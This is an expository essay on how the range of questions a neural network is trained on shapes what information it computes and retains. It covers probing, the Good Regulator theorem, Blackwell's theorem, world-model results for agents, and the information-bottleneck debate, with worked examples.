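# How the range of questions a model expects shapes what it computes and keeps

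## The question, and what it means for a model to keep information

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network an example, scoring its answer, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The examples are in effect a set of questions with right answers, such as which animal is in a photograph or which word comes next in a passage. Researchers call this set, together with how often each question comes up, the query distribution. A plainer name is "expected questions", though this doesn't mean that the network consciously anticipates anything.

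A photograph of a dog contains information that the label "dog" leaves out, such as the weather and the colour of the collar. According to a long-standing hypothesis, a trained network computes and stores only what its expected questions require. In the strong version, no method could recover the weather from the internal numbers of a network trained only to name the animal. In the weak version, training makes rewarded information easier to read, and the rest may well survive in a less convenient form. The difference matters most to anyone who inspects a model for information that its training never rewarded, since under the strong version there is none to find. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether irrelevant information is "suppressed, or just ignored", and found partial suppression in small image classifiers.

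### A record of eight facts

Suppose a record consists of eight independent yes/no facts, each as likely to be true as false. A machine reads the record, writes a summary, and then loses access to the record. Only then does it receive a question, which it must answer from the summary alone.

If the question is always about fact 3, the machine needs only two possible summaries, "yes" and "no", which take one bit. If the question may be about any of the eight facts, the machine needs eight bits, because each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible records needs its own summary. Any two different records differ in at least one fact, so if they shared a summary, the machine would give the same answer about that fact for both and be wrong about one of them. Giving two different inputs the same internal state is called aliasing, and it is harmless exactly when every expected question has the same answer for both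 inputs. If the questions cover only facts 1 to 4, 16 summaries are enough, and 16 records can safely share each one.

How often each question comes up also matters. Suppose 99 questions in 100 are about fact 3 and the other is about a different fact. A model that stores only fact 3, in one bit, answers 99.5% of questions correctly, because it guesses right half the time on the rare question. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, is half a percentage point. When memory is scarce, removing that regret may not be worth storing seven more bits.

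An answer can depend on many facts and still take little space to store. The answer to "Is the number of true facts even?" depends on all eight facts but fits in one bit, so a machine could compute it from the whole record and then keep only that bit.

The questions a machine faces set only a minimum on what it keeps. A machine that is asked only about fact 3 can still copy the whole record and answer just as well. In the standard terminology, a representation is the set of numbers inside a network that stands for an input at some layer or moment. It is sufficient for a set of questions if it allows answers as good as the input itself would allow, and minimal if it is sufficient and holds nothing more. The full copy is sufficient for fact 3, but only the single bit recording that fact is also minimal. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, explain that a minimal sufficient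 representation is attractive because it can replace the raw data with the least complexity and no loss on the task. But a representation is minimal only relative to some task, as *Geometric Factorization of Sufficient Harmonic Representations* (2026) points out for data with symmetries. A component that is redundant for naming an object in any orientation can be essential for predicting how the object will look after it is turned.

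In these terms, the strong form is the claim that training produces minimal representations. This claim is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model than to a dog classifier. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do your logits know?* that such a model has to support follow-up questions, captions and other targets that nobody can list in advance. The model is therefore near the 256-summary end of the example, where it could keep a great deal of information even if the strong form were true.

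### Three places to keep a fact

A language model can hold information in three places, and the pressure to discard it differs between them. The representation of the current input exists only while the model processes that input. Context memory is what the model carries forward from text it has already read. Some designs compress this memory into a fixed-size state, which poses the eight-fact problem directly because the model must write the state before the question comes. Transformers, the usual design for language models, instead store entries for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the memory grows with the text. The weights hold facts from the training data, such as a singer's birthplace, and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

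Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, measure the information that a network's weights hold about the training set separately from the information that its representation holds about the current input. They prove bounds that relate the two, but a network could still memorise much of its training set while reducing each new input to one bit.

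### Counting bits and reading them

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before anyone sees the summary, there is one bit of uncertainty about fact 3. An accurate copy of fact 3 removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. If noise flips the copy 11% of the time, about half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is about half a bit. If the copy is wrong half the time, the mutual information is zero.

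Achille and Soatto use this quantity to make the earlier definitions exact. Write x for the input, y for the right answer, z for the representation and I for mutual information. Then z is sufficient when I(z;y) = I(x;y), and minimal when I(z;x) is the smallest that any sufficient representation can have. They define a nuisance, n, as anything that affects the input but carries no information about the answer, and prove that a sufficient representation obeys

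I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

When the questions are only about fact 3, the right-hand side is 8 − 1 = 7 bits for a full copy of the eight-fact record, which is the information the copy contains about the other seven facts. It is zero for the one-bit summary. Achille and Soatto also rely on the standard result that processing cannot create information. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot recover a fact that an earlier layer lost.

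Mutual information takes no account of how hard the reading is. Scramble the record with a fixed, reversible code and it still holds eight bits. To find out what they can actually read, researchers train a probe: a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's representation, while the network itself stays frozen. One could show a network 2,000 records, save the numbers at one layer, train a probe on 1,500 of them to predict fact 5 and test it on the other 500. A score near 50% means the probe found nothing. A true accuracy of 90% leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty about fact 5, so the layer holds at least 0.53 bits about it. It may hold more, which a better probe would find. (Usable information is the name for what a reader of limited power can extract.)

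A probe score is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Probes on networks with random weights also recover a significant amount of information, because even random weights preserve much of the input. A powerful probe may score well by memorising patterns in its own training data. A low score can mean that the property is missing or that the probe is too weak.

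### Four conditions of a fact

At any place in a model, a fact may be absent, present but hard to read out, readable but unused, or used in the output.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) describes a case close to true absence of information. A network received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. It had to output the direction of the target that matched the board's dominant colour. The targets swapped colours at random, so the correct direction gave no information about the correct colour. After training from random weights, the last layer of a small five-layer network held about one bit about direction, and a decoder extracted almost nothing about colour. That result alone shows only that this decoder failed. But the last layer had just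 three units, and a plot of their activity showed red and green trials lying on top of one another, so a hidden code for colour is unlikely. The network needed the colour to choose a direction, so it used the colour early in the computation and no longer held it by the end.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) documents information that is present but hard to read out. Xu trained a small transformer to report how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets. Late in training, the fit of a linear probe for depth fell from 0.98 to 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit), but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.99. The cause was weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Removing it restored the linear fit to 0.99, and doubling it lowered the fit to 0.71, while the nonlinear probe stayed at 0.99 throughout. This is also a problem for a careless version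 of the weak form, because training rewarded the model for reporting depth, yet depth became less readable to a linear probe. The network itself still answered with about 98% accuracy, so calling information "readable" means little without specifying whether a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or the network is reading it.

Facts in a model's weights can be similarly hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage up to the missing fact, or a question placed in that passage. The same models failed on 25–33% when asked without the passage and without room to reason first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites related work in which a model ranks the correct answer above the alternatives but still fails to produce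 it over many attempts.

When a model gets a narrow question about a rich input, its internal states can contain readable information that it doesn't use. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed photographs to vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models, a linear probe on the internal states could tell whether the photograph contained a person, even though the question was about something else. Its accuracy was 94%, where chance was 50%. A probe on the two scores that decide between "Yes" and "No" did no better than chance. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available and does not establish that the model uses it. The chance-level result on the answer scores suggests that the person's presence made little difference to the answer, but only an intervention could settle this.

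Belinkov describes one such intervention, in which researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's representations and measured how much worse the model performed. Removing a property that probes could read very well did not always hurt performance much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes some decodable information as "leftover" from earlier processing, which later computation never accesses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests the same gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a philosophical requirement that a state represents something only if it carries the information and the system can exploit it.

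A fact is in use when changing it inside the network changes the output. A network can use a fact without being able to report it. In the checkerboard task, for example, colour influences every choice, but the network has no output for naming a colour. When a model does not report a fact, any of the four conditions could hold.

### What training rewards and what it leaves alone

The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. When every question is about fact 3, training adjusts the weights that help separate "yes" from "no" on fact 3. It corrects for fact 5 only while fact 5 affects the answer, since it then acts as noise and reduces accuracy. Training can remove this effect by blocking fact 5 at the input, or by letting it in and keeping later layers from using it. The error is the same either way, and once fact 5 stops affecting the answer,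 it causes no error for training to correct.

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, work this out for networks with purely linear layers. Each training step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

1 − η · a · E[x²],

where η is the step size, E[x²] is the average squared size of that input in the data, and a measures how strongly the later layers pass the signal on. If the product η · a · E[x²] stays at 0.01, the weight falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and practically vanishes after 1,000. But a is itself changing. If the later layers learn to ignore the signal first, a reaches zero, the factor becomes 1, and the weight stays where it is for the rest of training.

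Beneventano and colleagues prove that, in a simple network where each input has its own separate chain of weights, plain gradient descent on the full dataset rarely cuts every irrelevant input at the first layer. With two layers and seven irrelevant inputs, the chance that it cuts all seven at the first layer is below 1 in 128. An input that is always zero in the training data, like the corner pixels in a standard set of handwritten digits, produces no update, so its weights keep their random starting values.

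When a model does delete information, much of the deletion comes from other features of training. Computing each step from a small random batch of examples adds noise, and in the same analysis this noise shrinks irrelevant weights further, especially with small batches and large steps. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and only those that the gradient keeps rebuilding survive. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) states the general rule that training retains information it can reconstruct often enough to outlast the forgetting. The linear theory only partly applies to ordinary networks, where some weights on irrelevant inputs can grow if there is no weight decay.

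So two networks with the same expected questions can end up keeping different information. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the checkerboard experiment, but for the first 20 passes through the data they trained the network to report colour, then switched to direction only, as before. This time colour was still decodable from the last layer at the end of training. In a second experiment, they trained an image classifier to say only whether a picture's class number was odd or even. It learned information about the exact class during training, and discarded the extra information only when the batches were small and the learning rate was high. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives the related result that if a network moves on to a new task that activates none of its old features, those features receive no gradient and stay as they were.

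*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested networks meant to pass all information through a few human-named concepts. Several of these networks kept irrelevant details even though nothing in the task rewarded this, and some kept more than an ordinary network did. Only the models trained with an explicit penalty for keeping such details removed them consistently.

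## Theorems on what a model must keep to answer a given range of questions

We could count exactly what a machine must keep from the eight-fact record because the record determined the answer to every question. Data usually only make some answers more likely than others, and the questions may be decisions to make or goals to reach. Several theorems extend the count to these cases. Most of them rely on the same fact, that aliasing two inputs lowers performance when an expected question has different answers for them.

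### The Good Regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, acting on a system, such as the traffic around it. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They defined successful regulation as keeping the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, where entropy is a measure of scatter that is zero if the outcome is always the same. They claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. They concluded that a brain, so far as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its environment.

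To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes one that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would reduce the scatter, so the regulator was not optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

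Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. They call any such function a model, even a constant one. If shutting a valve keeps a cellar dry in any weather, then a regulator that always shuts the valve is optimal, as simple as possible, and in this sense a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator has access to the exact state of the system, so it does not show what a regulator has to work out or remember. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

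### Storing a summary before the game is known

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), a blog post, changed the set-up so that the regulator has to store information before it knows what it will need. The regulator receives data that give imperfect evidence about the hidden state of a system, stores a summary, and loses access to the data. A further input then selects the "game", which sets the value of each action in each state of the system. The regulator chooses an action using only the summary and its knowledge of the game.

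The proof uses the posterior, the probability of each possible state given the data. The expected payoff of any action in any game depends on the data only through the posterior. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the same actions are therefore best in every game, and a regulator that stores as little as possible will give both sets the same summary.

Suppose the games are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors the data can produce, the best action differs in at least one game. Wentworth calls such a set of games "sufficiently rich". If two sets of data with different posteriors shared a summary, the regulator would take the same action after both in a game where their best actions differ, and so lose payoff after at least one. Different posteriors therefore need different summaries. Together with the earlier result, this means that minimal summaries correspond one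 to one with posteriors. Each holds the posterior and nothing else, though the regulator may encode it in any way.

A small example shows how much the choice of game matters. The hidden state is a, b or c, and a posterior lists their probabilities in that order. The table gives the best bet for three posteriors in three games. In the first game, the player bets on "a" or "not a", and a correct bet pays 1. In the second, the player bets on b or c, and a correct bet pays 1; both bets lose if the state is a. The third is like the first, except that a correct bet on "not a" pays 2.

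| Posterior | "a" or "not a" | b against c | "not a" pays double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | a | b | not a |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | a | c | not a |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | a | b | a |

If the only bet is "a or not a", the regulator can merge the posteriors (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) without winning less often. It bets on a in both cases and wins 60% of the time, which is the best possible rate. Once a bet on b against c is possible, merging lowers its win rate. A regulator that can tell the two posteriors apart wins this bet 40% of the time. If the two are equally common, a regulator that has merged them wins only 20% of the time on average, because whichever side it picks has zero probability in half the cases.

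Even then, the regulator can merge (0.6, 0.4, 0) with (0.8, 0.2, 0), because the best bet in each game is the same under both posteriors. Changing the odds can separate them. If "not a" pays double, it is the best bet under the first posterior, where it is worth 0.8 and "a" is worth 0.6. Under the second, "a" is the best bet, since it is worth 0.8 and "not a" is worth 0.4. Each new set of odds separates some further posteriors. Requiring a sufficiently rich set of games is therefore a strong condition, because if the data can produce posteriors that are arbitrarily close together, the games must include bets at arbitrarily finely spaced odds.

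The theorem also requires optimal play. If b against c comes up once in 100 games, merging the first two posteriors lowers overall success by only 0.2 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable, as with the rare question about the eight-fact record.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell had worked out much of the underlying mathematics before Conant and Ashby wrote. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he asked when one experiment is more informative than another. An experiment here is anything that produces a result whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. A decision problem consists of a set of available actions and the loss each would bring in each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician can use it to achieve any expected losses that the other allows.

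Blackwell proved that replacing each result of an experiment with a list of probabilities doesn't change the achievable losses in any decision problem. The list is in effect the posterior of someone who initially thought all the states equally likely. This result is the part of Wentworth's argument that shows the posterior is enough for any game.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand, and is tossed ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but the posterior depends only on the number of heads, so 11 summaries are enough for every decision about which way the coin is biased. Six heads make it 84% likely that the coin favours heads, and seven make it 97% likely. All 11 summaries are necessary if bets at any odds are possible, but two are enough if the only question is an even bet on the direction of the bias, because the best bet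 then depends only on whether heads outnumber tails (after a tie, either bet is equally good).

The full result, now known as Blackwell's theorem, adds a test for when one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern statement of the test: the less useful experiment must be a garbling of the other, which means that someone who doesn't know the state could reproduce its results by adding noise to the other's. By this test, the number of heads is at least as useful as the full sequence of tosses. Anyone who knows there were seven heads can shuffle seven heads and three tails into a random order, and sequences made this way have the same statistics as real ones, whichever coin it is. The number of heads therefore keeps everything the tosses revealed about the coin, even though it leaves out their order.

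In 1951 Blackwell could prove the complete equivalence only for two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. It also introduces weaker comparisons that cover only decision problems with a limited number of choices. When the range of decisions is narrower, an experiment has to meet fewer conditions to count as good enough.

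### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The results so far concern a single decision. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent, a program that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action in each state leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of all these transition probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the door". On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ limits its regret.

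Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the choices of any such agent. Suppose the outsider wants to know how likely a button is to open a door. The agent is told that it succeeds if it first steps left and the door then opens at most k times in 100 presses, or if it first steps right and the door then opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal agent steps right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. The outsider tries each k in turn and learns from where the agent switches that the probability is about 0.7.

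For an agent that is less than optimal, the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.022 with 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit on the error at 1,001 sub-goals is about 0.0015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that if the goals concern only the next step, even an optimal agent's choices place no useful limit on any transition probability.

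They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent with a single purpose needs to know far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider agents that maximise one fixed reward. They calculate how much someone who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from seeing the optimal policy (the rule that assigns an action to each state). By symmetry, every possible policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 5²⁰ possible policies, so learning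 which one is optimal conveys 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. Fully describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, each a real number. The 46-bit figure is the same for every reward that is not constant across states.

What an agent must know also depends on whether its goals refer to hidden states or only to its observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the reconstruction to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that flips a fair coin on every either-or goal achieves at least half the best success rate and reveals nothing. The result holds even if all states look alike to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent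 observes, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

### Betting tests and the cost of merging histories

Few real agents are good at every goal in a large family. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average, and uses this to study what an agent must keep in memory when it can't see the full state.

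The agent has a history of observations and actions. A test names a sequence of future actions and an event, for example that after going through the next two doors the agent will see a red wall. The agent bets for or against the event, the actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. Let p be the true probability of the event given the history. The best possible success rate is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and regret is the fraction of it that the agent gives up. If p is 0.8 and the agent always bets against the event, it succeeds 20% of the time when it could have succeeded 80% of the time, so its regret is 0.75. In general, if p lies a distance m from ½ and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w,

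regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

When p is at least γ away from ½, a wrong bet therefore costs at least c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

Suppose two histories end with the same observation and leave the agent in the same memory state, but for some test the event has probability at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The agent's bet depends only on its memory, so it bets for the event equally often after both. If it does so 90% of the time, it bets on the less likely outcome 10% of the time after the first history and 90% of the time after the second. These two error rates add up to 100% however often the agent bets for the event. The two regrets therefore add up to at least c(γ), and their average is at least c(γ)/2.

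To turn this into a bound on memory, draw a pair of histories and a test at random. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories and that the test separates them in this way. Then

average regret ≥ q · c(γ) / 2.

With γ = 0.3, c(γ) is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. If q is 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.075. Conversely, if an agent's average regret is 0.01, its q is at most about 0.027.

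This guarantee is weaker for topics that come up less often. Nayebi shows that if the tests fall into separate topics, the limit on q within one topic is the overall limit divided by that topic's share of the tests. For the agent with regret of 0.01, a topic that makes up half the tests has a limit of about 5%. For a topic that makes up one test in 100, the formula gives 267%, which is above 100% and therefore sets no limit, so an agent can have very low average regret and keep nothing about that topic.

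These bets reveal only which side of ½ a probability lies on. To prove it, Nayebi describes an environment in which future observations are either all 0, with some probability r above ½, or all 1. The best bet on every test is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so even a perfect agent's bets don't reveal r. No fair bet for or against an event can distinguish the posteriors (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) either, because no event is more likely than not under one and less likely than not under the other. The bet on b against c could distinguish them only because both sides lose when the state is a.

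Threshold bets remove this limitation by having the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. A bet on b is better than a 20% ticket under (0.6, 0.4, 0) and worse under (0.6, 0, 0.4), so the agent's choice distinguishes the two posteriors.

An outsider can also estimate the probability itself by varying the ticket. Suppose the event has probability 0.73 and the agent faces ten tickets with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent prefers the event to the seven worst tickets but not to the three best, which gives an estimate of 7/10. Nayebi proves that with K tickets, the average squared error of such estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten tickets and an optimal agent, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the bound rises to about 0.15, so it guarantees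 precise estimates only when the agent is very close to optimal.

Nayebi also proves a version of the world-model theorem for agents whose regret is low only on average. This helps explain why the reconstruction worked for the 20-state agents even though each failed completely on some goals.

### Behaviour and structure

A common objection is that these theorems describe behaviour and leave open what happens inside the agent. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes this point about the original theorem, his own extension of it, and a simpler theorem that Wentworth proves as a step towards the one about stored summaries. All three show that a good regulator acts like one that computes the posterior, and any mechanism that produces the same actions is equally acceptable. Richens and colleagues similarly accept that their proof shows that an agent's choices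 encode a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best first step for every either-or goal would encode the transition probabilities as well as a simulator would.

The objection is weaker against Wentworth's theorem about summaries and Nayebi's memory bound, because both concern an internal state that exists after the data are gone but before the question arrives. If two histories often call for opposite, confident bets, a successful agent must be in different states after them. So for distinctions that matter to the tests, low regret rules out absence, the first of the four conditions a fact can be in. The fact may still be hard to read, because the memory could hold it in a scrambled code.

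A reader of Harwood's post raised a different objection, that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) deal with such cases by treating the model as an observer's interpretation. They describe an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which of their joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the pair stays in good states for ever.

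The observer can then pick a set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it in this set, and treats the list as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the reading leave possible. In this sense every good regulator, including the thermostat, has a model.

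The model may be trivial, however. A thermostat that is either heating or idle has two internal states, so it stores one bit and can have at most two beliefs, perhaps "between 19 and 22 degrees" and "between 21 and 25 degrees". Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief that never changes, and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs shift with every clue. They add that a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system. If even a doorstop has a model, learning that a system has one reveals very little about it. The useful quantity is the number of different internal states the task requires, which the theorems about stored summaries measure.

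### A floor without a ceiling

Like the machine that copied the whole eight-fact record, an agent that stores its entire history satisfies all of these theorems. They set a minimum for what an agent must keep, and set a maximum only where one is assumed.

Wentworth requires memory to be the smallest summary that still allows optimal play. Nayebi, in a separate result, adds the condition that memory never separates two histories if every test gives them the same confident best bet, or no confident bet at all. If regret also approaches zero, and the tests are varied enough to expose every remaining difference, then memory must hold exactly the distinctions that matter to the tests. Any two agents that meet these conditions have equivalent memories, meaning that a fixed mapping translates each agent's states into the other's. Without the added condition, one agent could keep only those distinctions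 and another could keep everything, with the same regret.

The theorems establish only what a model must keep to pass the tests they consider. Nayebi gives an example of a question that even a perfect world model leaves open. In one version of a machine, a hidden coin flip decides which of two states comes next, whichever of two buttons the agent presses. In another version, the coin flip and the button decide it together, so pressing the other button would have reversed the result. In both versions each button leads to each state half the time, so no goal about future states can distinguish the versions. Suppose the agent presses the first button. Pressing the other would have led to the same state in the first version and to the opposite state in the second. No amount of success at reaching goals shows that the agent knows which of these would have happened.

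The floor is also hard to apply to a deployed system. Regret measures the distance from the best possible performance, which is known in a 20-state environment but not for a language model answering questions about law or medicine. The share of questions on each subject is also uncertain. In practice, the theorems are more useful for ruling out possibilities. For example, a model that reliably gives different correct answers about two documents after it has lost access to them can't have stored the two in the same way.

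The strong form of the hypothesis requires that a model keep everything it needs to answer its range of questions and nothing more. None of these proofs shows that a model that performs well keeps nothing more. Either limited memory or the training process would have to prevent it from keeping more, and information-bottleneck theory is the main attempt to show that training does so.

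## Information-bottleneck theory: whether training discards the rest

Information-bottleneck theory limits how much information a model keeps by penalizing every bit, whereas the theorems about agents set no upper limit. It originally described the ideal summary of some data. Since 2015 it has also included the hypothesis that, in ordinary training, a network first learns to answer its questions and then discards the information in the input that it doesn't need to answer them.

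### A price on every stored bit

Write X for the input, Y for the right answer and Z for the representation. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing the representation that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the representation holds about the input, useful or not, which the objective penalizes. The second is the number of bits it holds about the answer, which the objective rewards. β sets the weight of the second term, so one bit about the answer offsets β bits about the input. If β is 1 or less, storing nothing is best, because a summary of the input can't hold more information about the answer than about the input itself. As β grows, the best representation comes closer to a minimal sufficient one.

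Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D. The right answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 for A and B, and 0.1 for C and D. Knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the input carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. The table compares four summaries at two exchange rates, and a lower objective is better. The noisy summary records the wrong pair 11% of the time.

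| What the summary records | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective, β = 2 | Objective, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair (A/B or C/D), with noise | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| The pair, exactly | 1 | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.59 |
| The input, exactly | 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

One bit is therefore enough to hold all the information the input contains about the answer. The full copy uses a second bit that adds nothing about the answer at any β. At β = 2, the noisy record does better than the exact pair because it saves half a bit of storage while losing 0.23 bits about the answer.

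Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, give the general form of the best summary:

p(z|x) = p(z) · exp(−β · D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / N(x).

Here p(z|x) is the chance that input x receives code z, N(x) makes the chances add up to one, and D measures how far the answer's probabilities given x are from its probabilities given z. The input affects p(z|x) only through p(y|x). The answer has the same probabilities given A as given B, so the best summary always treats A and B alike, as Wentworth's regulator merges data with the same posterior.

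### From one question to a family

We can add a second question, whose answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B, and 0.5 for C and D. A sufficient summary then needs three values, "A", "B" and "C or D". They take 1.5 bits on average, because "C or D" comes up half the time and needs only a one-bit code. A third question that separates C from D in the same way raises the requirement to two bits, which is the whole input, so no further question can raise it.

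Replacing I(Z;Y) with an average over the questions, weighted by frequency, takes account of how often each question comes up. Recording which of A and B occurred takes half a bit and adds 0.27 bits of information about the answer to the second question. This exact record lowers the objective once β is above about 5.6 if the three questions are equally common, or above about 188 if the second question comes up once in 100 times.

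For something like a photograph, nobody can list all the questions in advance. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, start instead from what the questions ignore. They first declare some inputs equivalent, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy. They then consider every task whose answer has the same probabilities for equivalent inputs. Let M be a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent. Dubois and colleagues prove that predicting M(X) is the hardest task in the family, so a representation that is good enough for M(X) is good enough for all the others. The number of bits needed is

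Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ,

where H is entropy and δ is the loss, in bits, that one is willing to accept on each task. For ten tosses of a fair coin and questions that never depend on the order, M is the number of heads. Storing it takes about 2.7 bits, compared with 10 for the full sequence. Similarly, a thousand questions about the four inputs need only one bit if none of them separates A from B or C from D. The requirement therefore depends on which distinctions the questions draw, however many questions there are.

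Dubois and colleagues also trained image compressors on this principle. One term in the training objective penalised the number of bits used, and another rewarded keeping the information needed to identify the original image from an altered copy. One compressor used 48 bits for a handwritten digit, compared with 130 for a conventional neural compressor. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method needed less than a thousandth of the space of JPEG files, with no loss of classification accuracy. This shows how much a model could discard and still answer its questions. But these compressors were explicitly trained to discard information, and ordinary training has no term that rewards this.

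### The dispute over compression

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed that deep networks approach the bottleneck limit anyway. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on small networks with 12 binary inputs, which gave 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a single yes/no answer. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded which input patterns fell into each bin.

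The estimates changed in two phases. The layers gained information about the answer during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of training on small batches. They argued that once the error is small, the weights change at random, which removes information irrelevant to the answer. They believed compression was largely why deep networks generalise, meaning they do well on new examples.

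Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and the network still generalised well.

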